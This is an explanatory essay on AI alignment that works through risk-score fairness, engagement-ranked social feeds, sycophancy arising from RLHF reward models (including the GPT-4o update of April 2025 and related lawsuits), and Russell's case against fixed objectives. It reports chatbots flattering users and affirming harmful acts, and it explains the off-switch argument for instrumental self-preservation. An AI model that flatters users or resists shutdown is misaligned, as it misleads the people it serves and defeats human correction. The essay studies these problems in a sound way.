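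A little algebra shows why these conditions conflict. A group's average score is px + (1 − p)y, and calibration requires this to equal p. Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their rearrest rates must be the same. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0 and the division is impossible. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to human judges as well as algorithms.

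ProPublica found that COMPAS correctly ranked the risk of two randomly chosen defendants only 63.6 percent of the time.

Both sides of this dispute also used rearrest as a proxy for crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so some people who were never rearrested may have reoffended. The proxy can also create a false difference in risk between groups. Suppose half of each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 80 percent of the offenders in one group and 60 percent in the other. The rearrest rates will be 40 and 30 percent. Scores calibrated to rearrests will then be higher on average for the first group, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

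### Misalignment, biased data or institutional choice

Asking whether a better predictor would have solved the problem helps separate these explanations. It wouldn't have for the health-cost tool, because more accurate cost predictions would still underrate the needs of Black patients. The spending records reflected unequal access to care, but they weren't wrong as records of spending, and changing the target made a large difference, so "biased data" isn't quite the right diagnosis either. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* calls the problem "label bias", where the label is the outcome a model learns to predict.

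The tool looks misaligned by Shah and colleagues' test, because the harm came from its training. Its stated goal was to identify patients with complex health needs, and the manufacturer's willingness to change the target suggests that the company hadn't intended the result. Both points weaken the objection that the programmes exist partly to save money, so a hospital that wanted savings got roughly what it asked for.

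Institutions still had chances to catch the problem. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that developers may not have realised how unequal access to care would affect a cost-based proxy, and that compliance teams may not have known how to audit it. Clinicians may not have realised that a low score could reflect a lack of treatment rather than good health.

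A more accurate predictor wouldn't have fixed the pneumonia model either, since it would have learned the asthma pattern at least as well. Whether the model was wrong depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers it a good model for health insurers, but one that needs repair before doctors use it to make treatment decisions. Insurers presumably want to know how patients will fare under normal care, which is what the records show. The model was misaligned with the use the researchers intended for it.

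Better prediction would reduce the conflict between the two standards in COMPAS, so part of the problem is the tool's limited ability to predict, but it wouldn't fix the use of rearrest as a proxy. Much of the harm depends on what courts do with the scores. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. With ProPublica's error rates and a one-year difference between the two sentences, Black defendants who don't reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more, on average, than white defendants who don't. If a high score led to extra support instead, the same errors would mean that more Black defendants got help.

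*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) separates the fairness of a model from the justice of the decisions based on it, which makes it easier to find the source of unfairness. ProPublica's figures concern the fairness of the model, since they count mistaken ratings rather than the time people spent in jail because of them.

Christian's thesis fits the two hospital tools best. Like the boat in CoastRunners, both did well on a plausible measure but failed at the real task. Christian has also applied the idea to newer systems. His *Research* page lists studies of reward models and a piece naming a binary performance metric as an "unexamined cause" of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

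But these tools provide little evidence about other dangers people associate with advanced AI. They didn't take actions of their own or look for ways to raise a score. People could correct them by changing a target or a weight, and the tools didn't resist. Two systems can have the same kind of flaw without being equally dangerous or equally easy to fix.

### Whose values should count

The COMPAS dispute would remain even if courts had a perfect record of who had reoffended, unless the two groups reoffended at the same rate or the tool could predict perfectly. A defendant who won't reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate. A judge may care more that a high score means the same thing for everyone, and a potential victim may worry most about false negatives.

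Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false positive. If it costs k times as much, a court minimises the total cost by flagging everyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + k). The cut-off is about 28 percent when k is 2.6 but only about 6 percent when k is 15, so a court that chooses a higher k will flag more people by mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a standard of fairness, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

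Christian also says in the interview with Wiblin and Harris that theoretical papers often imagine one human who builds one robot to do what that human wants, which doesn't describe a language model that a company controls and other people use. It doesn't describe COMPAS either. Northpointe designed the tool, the county used it, and the results affected defendants, who couldn't inspect the calculation. Aligning COMPAS with the intentions of Northpointe or the county would not satisfy a defendant who rejects their standard of fairness.

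*AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* argues for involving communities in health AI, partly because people who understand health inequalities can spot bad assumptions. Their involvement might have exposed the flaw in the health-cost tool, which few people would defend once they understood it. It would help less with COMPAS, because well-informed people still disagree about which standard matters more. Gabriel's search for principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse faces the same difficulty. Someone has to choose, and a legislature or court that explains its decision in public has a better claim to make that choice than a company that keeps its calculations secret.

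Regulators have made some of these choices. From May 2025, a US rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act required federally funded health-care organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify care-decision tools with inputs that measure traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. This focus on inputs is poorly suited to the health-cost tool, which excluded race and was biased because of its target. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It classes some other tools for predicting reoffending as high-risk, but it doesn't govern how a Florida court uses COMPAS.

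## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies use software to score posts, and they show each user the highest-scoring posts first. The score predicts engagement, such as whether the user will click on a post, reply to it or spend time on it. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

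The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a click is worth 1 point, a reply 10 points and each minute of viewing 1 point. The table uses invented predictions for one user.

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Expected minutes of viewing | Score | Would she choose it on reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at the party she votes for | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 1.60 | No |
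| Long article about local schools | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Friend's news about a new job | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.80 | Yes |

The insult ranks first because she may well write an angry reply, which earns as many points as a grateful one. If a reply were worth 4 points, the article would win by 1.14 to 1.12. Better predictions wouldn't help, because the target is wrong, as it was with the health-cost tool.

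### Serving impulses or changing people

In this example, the ranking serves an impulse the user already has. Stuart Russell makes the stronger claim that a system can get more clicks by changing the user. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, a podcast that interviewed him, his book *Human Compatible* (2019) argues that people with strong political opinions are easier to predict, so an algorithm that pushes someone towards such opinions, whatever they are, can then recommend videos the person is more likely to watch. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) makes the general point that a machine might gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

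The two claims differ in what the system has to optimise. Suppose a user sees 30 posts a day and clicks on 10 percent of them, which comes to 300 clicks in 100 days. A second feed promotes partisan posts for the first 20 days, and the user clicks on 5 percent of these. After that, the user is a committed partisan who clicks on 15 percent of posts. The second feed gets 30 clicks in the first 20 days and 360 in the next 80, or 390 in total.

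A system that picks each post for its chance of an immediate click would produce the second feed only by accident, because that feed loses clicks from the first day. A system that successfully maximises clicks over the whole 100 days would produce it by design. A company might also end up with the second feed without such a system. Milli and colleagues note that platforms run randomised tests to find the algorithms that best retain users, and a long enough test could favour an algorithm that happens to change people.

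Russell's claim therefore needs evidence that feeds influence users' opinions, that users engage more once their opinions have changed, and that training or testing favours the ranking because of this increased engagement.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking matched what users wanted. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

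The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Participants asked whether they wanted to see such tweets rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

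This supports the weaker claim, at least for politics, since the ranking held people's attention with political tweets they valued less. But the differences in what people wanted were small, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The audit captured each feed at a single moment, so it couldn't show whether the algorithm had changed anyone over time.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a later experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders write ranking algorithms. William Brady and colleagues built three feeds and randomly assigned 2,000 users among them for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the election and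 nearly 80 percent after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they didn't post, like or share significantly more or less than users of the other feeds.

### Evidence that feeds change people

Russell's example was YouTube, whose algorithm reportedly nudged users towards extreme political views to keep them watching. Milli and colleagues cite later studies that weaken this example, because they found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

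During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. They found no significant effect on users' hostility towards the opposing party between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. A companion study found that reshared posts spread political news but had no detectable effect on beliefs. These results are evidence against ranking having a quick, reversible effect on polarisation. However, Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that the experiments couldn't show whether earlier exposure to the algorithm had already shaped people's views. Milli and colleagues add that changing a few users' feeds can't show how ranking affects what everyone else posts.

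Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem of earlier exposure in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. For users who had been on the chronological feed before the experiment, switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement. It also made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

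Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, explains that these users still followed accounts they had added while the algorithm was on. This is the best evidence here that a feed can have a lasting effect on people's opinions, and it suggests why the Meta experiments may not have detected one.

The experiment does not establish Russell's claim. Engagement may have risen because the algorithm chose more appealing posts, and the change in opinion may have played no part. Russell's mechanism would also push people towards strong opinions of any kind, but the experiment found a shift in one direction on current issues and no effect on party identification.

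In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the content of feeds more directly. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts on X that expressed several antidemocratic or hostile partisan attitudes, such as support for political violence. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved these posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to other participants' feeds. Control groups saw their usual feeds. In total, 1,256 people completed the study.

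Participants then rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.48 points colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers estimated that each effect equalled about three years of change in American partisan feeling. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller.

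The experiment shows that the mix of posts in a feed can change how people feel about their opponents, which is one part of Russell's claim, but it offers little support for the rest. People who saw more hostile posts didn't share or like significantly more posts, or visit significantly more often. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones.

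The weaker claim has good support, but none of these experiments tested the stronger one, that a ranking system gained clicks by making people more predictable. That mechanism remains plausible, though nobody in these studies has observed it from start to finish.

### Verdicts, settlements and allegations

Thousands of lawsuits in the United States accuse social media companies of harming children and teenagers, and few have reached a verdict. In the first individual case to go to trial, in Los Angeles in 2026, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman known as KGM by designing their services to be addictive. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026) reports a combined penalty of $6 million. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction'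 Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July.

A New Mexico jury also found Meta liable for harms to children. In August, according to MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'* (2026), a judge there ordered the company to pay $567 million for creating a nuisance and to limit under-18s to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram. The combined penalty came to $942 million. A separate New Mexico order, for $25 billion, was for deception about users' data, not addictive design.

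Other cases ended in settlements, without a finding on the claims. In August, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it had designed addictive products for children. *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the company also accepted a default limit of two hours a day for under-18s. The plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial alleged that features such as endless scrolling kept them hooked and harmed their mental health, but the trial got no further than jury selection. Meta settled on October 30, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap, the maker of Snapchat, settled the following Monday.

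The KGM verdict concerns one person and the design of whole services. It supports the view that a product built to hold attention can injure a user, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking formula, and it has no bearing on whether algorithms make people more predictable.

### Did the companies get what they wanted?

A company that sells advertising wants people to stay on its platform, and engagement ranking helps keep them there. One could therefore argue that the only misalignment is between the interests of the company and those of its users. Unlike OpenAI, which never wanted its boat to go in circles, a platform does want the viewing time. The 80,000 Hours summary of Russell's book acknowledges that a company may leave a harmful recommender running because it makes money. The KGM verdict also fits this reading, since the jury held the companies responsible for how they designed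 their services.

The objection is mostly right if alignment means doing what the people responsible intend. But a company can want viewing time without wanting everything that produces it, and Twitter presumably never set out to show people angrier political tweets. The maker of the health-cost tool was in a similar position until researchers told it about the bias, after which it tested a new target. A company that learns of a side effect and keeps its formula has accepted that effect, and it is then hard to argue that the algorithm departs from the company's intentions.

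Russell's stronger claim, that the algorithms alter people's political beliefs to make those people easier to predict, would change this assessment if it were true. Such an algorithm would be misaligned with the company as well as the user, because it would be using a method that its designers hadn't chosen and might not know about.

### Ranking by stated preferences

One remedy is to ask people what they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the roughly 20 tweets they had collected for each participant. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up a new feed. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's own.

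The new feed was less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It also cut hostility towards the reader's own side while leaving hostility towards the other side about the same. People who choose their own feeds may therefore see fewer tweets from their opponents but about as much hostility towards them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. The simulation had only 20 tweets to choose from, about half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so it can't show what a platform could do with its full supply.

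It also can't show what the change would cost a company, because nobody used the simulated feed. Twitter's experiments suggest that replacing engagement ranking with a chronological feed reduces viewing time. Gentler changes may reduce it less. Brady and colleagues tested a feed that demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts visited X 1.49 times a day, compared with 1.53 for their control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

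Platforms also lack enough data on what users say they want, because users rarely fill in surveys or press a "Do not recommend" button. A company that ranked its feed by stated preferences would have to predict most of them, and those predictions would become a new proxy for what users want, just as predicted approval is a proxy for chatbots trained on human approval.

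## Chatbots trained to please their users

Developers teach chatbots how to behave partly by asking people which answers they prefer. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model that can already write fluently gives two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. That person usually follows the developer's guidelines on being helpful, honest and harmless.

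The developer then trains a reward model on thousands of these choices. It reads a request and an answer and outputs a single number, r. As Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, developers typically use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

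P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one. If one scores 1 point higher, the predicted chance that a person will prefer it is 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

In the last step, the chatbot answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, without anyone having to read them. Developers usually include a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the reward model is only a proxy and hard optimisation can exploit its errors. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the result that this training approximates. The formula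 multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger β means a weaker penalty.

### How flattery can earn the higher score

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to put his savings into a café. The chatbot could say frankly that the rent is more than the café is likely to earn, or it could flatter him by praising his courage and telling him to go ahead. Raters can see at once which answer is more pleasant, but they would have to check the figures to see which is right. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters choose the flattering one.

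A reward model that fits these choices scores the flattering answer higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If the original chatbot gave the flattering answer 20 percent of the time, training changes that share as follows.

| β | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 94% |

The raters were fairly evenly split, but the chatbot ended up flattering almost everyone. The reward model predicted the raters' choices correctly, but those choices were a poor guide to good advice.

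### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with, flatter or validate users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

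OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

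A small change in the weights can make a flattering answer score higher than a frank one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while the flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 60 percent of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.68 to 0.66. If it has 50 percent, the flattering answer does, 0.70 to 0.65. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from that signal.

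Before releasing the update, OpenAI had tested it on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding and general behaviour. The model did well, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was badly suited to finding a fault that users enjoyed, because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are close to what the training had just rewarded.

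Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because users responded positively, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users like the model.

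This is a clearer case of misalignment than the engagement-ranked feeds, because OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy. The decision to overrule the testers was a failure of deployment by people, not by the model. However, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes lawsuits in which eight US state attorneys general cite sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and increase engagement. If the attorneys general are right, OpenAI is closer to a social media company that got the viewing time it wanted.

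### What flattering answers do to people

Sycophancy continued after OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o. Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared the responses of 11 leading models with those of people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). The models affirmed what users had done 49 percent more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. The difference is relative, so if people approved of 40 actions out of 100, the models would approve of about 60.

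The technology news site The Decoder describes one case from the study, in which someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether this was wrong. The most popular human reply on Reddit explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o replied that the person's intention to clean up was "commendable" and that it was unfortunate the park had no bins. Reddit users may be blunter than most people, which would make the models look more flattering by comparison.

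Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, participants talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. A single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the conflict, and more convinced that they were right. They still rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

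User approval is a risky training signal. When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel, only that person rates the answer, and the other person in the quarrel has no say. Users who come away feeling vindicated are more likely to press thumbs-up, and training on those ratings makes the chatbot more likely to tell the next user that they were right too.

The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, such as apologise, which may differ from what they later did. The experiments also can't show how months of such conversations would affect people. Cheng and colleagues studied the general population because earlier work had already pointed to risks for people vulnerable to manipulation or delusion.

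### Users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports the shares, and The Decoder converts them into numbers of people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
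|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The last two rows add up to 2.4 million, a figure eMarketer takes from Wired. But OpenAI warned that the categories overlap, so the total counts some people twice.

OpenAI also cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure, partly because they are rare. If 1,000 people in a million are planning suicide, a detector that finds 900 of them and wrongly flags just 0.06 percent of everyone else will flag about 600 people by mistake. The measured share will then be 0.15 percent instead of the true 0.1 percent, and two in five of the people flagged will not be planning suicide. The detector will also miss anyone who doesn't mention their plans to the chatbot.

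Even if these figures were perfectly accurate, they wouldn't show that ChatGPT had caused the crises. Many people have suicidal thoughts for reasons unrelated to a chatbot, and some of them will turn to one for help. With hundreds of millions of users, ChatGPT would receive many such messages even if it had no effect on anyone's mental health or made most of these people feel better. To show causation, researchers would have to compare these users with similar people who didn't use ChatGPT, or who used a version that responded differently. The figures do show that a small change in how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis could affect a great many of them.

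OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced the responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent. This figure measures the quality of the responses, not their effect on users.

In May 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT now also uses "safety summaries" to help it recognise risks that only become clear over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. Training the model on user approval alone would therefore have done little to make it use them.

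### Raine v. OpenAI and the other lawsuits

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, he had started using ChatGPT as a study aid the previous September, and his parents allege that it later encouraged him to harm himself and told him how. They sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve.

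Under strict liability, the parents don't have to prove that OpenAI was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains the parents' argument that ChatGPT was a defective product because it wasn't as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. They still have to show that the defect contributed to their son's death.

In February 2026, a judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI in California's state courts, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine among the 12. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to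 harm themselves. In August, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a related federal case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In October, the eight states filed their lawsuits, which mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. Four more people or families sued in San Francisco that week, and Bernard and Hendrix report that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect these cases to join the coordinated ones.

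None of these rulings decided whether ChatGPT caused a death, so its role is still an allegation. OpenAI has admitted that the April 2025 update was sycophantic, that it had no release test for sycophancy, and that it overrode its testers' doubts. But that version was available for only a few days, and Raine died before its release, so his parents' case depends entirely on how earlier versions behaved. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed that flattering answers can change people's intentions in ordinary conflicts, but not that they can lead someone to suicide. Chat records can show what ChatGPT wrote to a particular person, but a court would still have to judge whether that person would have lived if it had responded differently.

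### Ten reward models, one question

OpenAI traced its failure to its reward signals, but outsiders can't inspect them. Brian Christian, whose book connected biased risk scores to the dangers of advanced AI, has since studied reward models that other developers have made public. He and his colleagues chose ten that did well on a standard benchmark, all built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. They had each reward model score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and there were about 256,000 of them for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama.

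Two reward models from the same developer gave their highest scores to very different words: variations on "love", "wonder" and "hope" in one, and "freedom" in the other. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals" in one and "blacks" in the other. The researchers suspect that these words appear disproportionately in training examples that raters rejected as unsafe. If so, the raters were objecting to abuse of a group, but the reward models learned to penalise any mention of it.

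The researchers also compared the ten reward models' rankings with human choices from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million comparisons between things, people and concepts. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. Ignoring ties, two reward models put about 78 percent of pairs in the same order, while a reward model and the website's users agreed on about 65 percent. On the list of more than 7,000 items, people ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the reward models was 320th. People ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models ranked the term about 6,600th.

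The website's users aren't representative of the public. They also saw pictures and answered a vaguer question, "Which do you rank higher?", so their rankings were likely to differ somewhat from the reward models' scores. These factors can't explain why the models' scores differed from each other, since all the models scored the same answers to the same question.

### Same examples, different values

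Among the ten public reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "family", lower. This may be because developers trained the ten on different examples. To test this, Christian and colleagues built their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical examples and training settings, and compared the scores for achievement words with those for relationship words.

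When the two new reward models were trained on about 77,000 human preferences, the gap between them narrowed at first, but it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through and never closed. The researchers found the same leanings in the original language models, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained on human preferences. Llama's word probabilities already favoured achievement, and Gemma's favoured relationships.

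In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from another dataset, the gap shrank as the data grew, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preferences. But that result covers one contrast in values and one pair of models. When the researchers added reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese family of language models, the gap between these and the other two remained even after 100,000 preferences. A large gap also remained between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 preferences, although their developers had used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings.

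The evidence comes mainly from one-word answers, and the models the researchers trained themselves were small. The researchers didn't test whether a chatbot trained with the Llama-based reward model would give more individualistic advice than a chatbot trained with the Gemma-based one. The leanings may persist in larger systems, because the difference between the Llama and Gemma language models generally grew with their size.

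Teaching values by example therefore has two weaknesses. The first is that examples never cover every situation, and where they run out, a reward model's scores depend partly on the language model it was built from. Developers can reduce this problem by collecting more varied examples and checking a language model's leanings before building on it. The second is that the examples themselves favour flattery, which makes it harder to fix in this way. If most people prefer the answer that tells them to open the café, a million more comparisons will only teach the reward model to predict that preference more accurately.

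After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help in cases like the café, where the owner eventually finds out that the advice was bad. It would help less with a quarrel, because someone who never apologised may stay satisfied with the chatbot that told them they were right.

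## Stuart Russell's argument against fixed objectives

Stuart Russell thinks no reward people can write down, even one for users' long-term satisfaction, will be good enough once machines become much more capable. In *Human Compatible* (2019) and *If We Succeed* (2022), he argues that designers should build machines that are unsure what people want and keep learning it from them, rather than machines with fixed objectives.

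### The standard model

Russell calls the usual approach to AI the "standard model", in which people supply an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route planner, for example, takes a destination and a travel time for each road, then looks for the fastest route. For a reinforcement learning system, the objective is a reward function. Under the standard model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objective, whatever that objective is. Russell points out that researchers in control theory, statistics and economics also tend to assume that somebody has already decided what to minimise or maximise.

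This works well when a machine can't do much. In a 2026 interview, described in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell gave the example of a robot that can only move around a laboratory. Its operators can tell it to go to the lift or greet a visitor, and they can foresee most of what might follow.

### King Midas

In the Greek myth, King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food, his drink and his family turned to gold too. His wish was clear, but it left out exceptions that must have seemed too obvious to mention. Russell thinks people will almost always make this mistake when they write objectives for machines that act in the real world. One of his examples is a domestic robot that cooks the family cat for dinner, because its objective doesn't reflect that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value.

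The earlier cases support Russell here. The score in CoastRunners left out finishing the race, and the health-cost tool's target left out untreated illness. But an incomplete objective can be harmless, like the reward for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, and people can often repair a harmful one, as the health-cost tool's manufacturer did. Russell's argument therefore depends on his claim that such repairs will become harder as machines become more capable.

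### "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead"

A more capable machine is better at finding ways to raise its score, including ways its designers would hate. Russell argues that it would also have a reason to stop people from changing its objective.

A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee would have a reason to keep itself from being switched off. If there is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and nothing else can go wrong, disabling the off-switch raises its chance of success from 90 to 100 percent. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, which makes staying switched on an instrumental goal, as the researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008. Leaving self-preservation out of the robot's objective doesn't prevent this, because the robot protects itself only to fetch the coffee.

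Russell thinks his argument requires only a highly competent machine and people who are bad at stating their preferences. The machine doesn't have to become conscious or invent its own goals.

This part of Russell's argument assumes that the machine can foresee being switched off, has some way to prevent it and chooses whatever best serves its goal. The boat, the risk scores and the engagement-ranked feeds showed no sign of meeting all three conditions, so they are poor evidence for it. It has some mathematical support from Thornley (2024). *The shutdown problem* proves three theorems suggesting that agents which satisfy "some innocuous-seeming conditions" will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even to their own disadvantage.

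### Three principles and the assistance game

Russell proposes building machines on three principles:

1. The machine's only purpose is to realise human values.
2. The machine is initially uncertain what those values are.
3. The machine learns about them from human behaviour.

Behaviour here includes requests, commands and even inaction. The machine learns from what it sees without copying it. A robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning should learn that the owner wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

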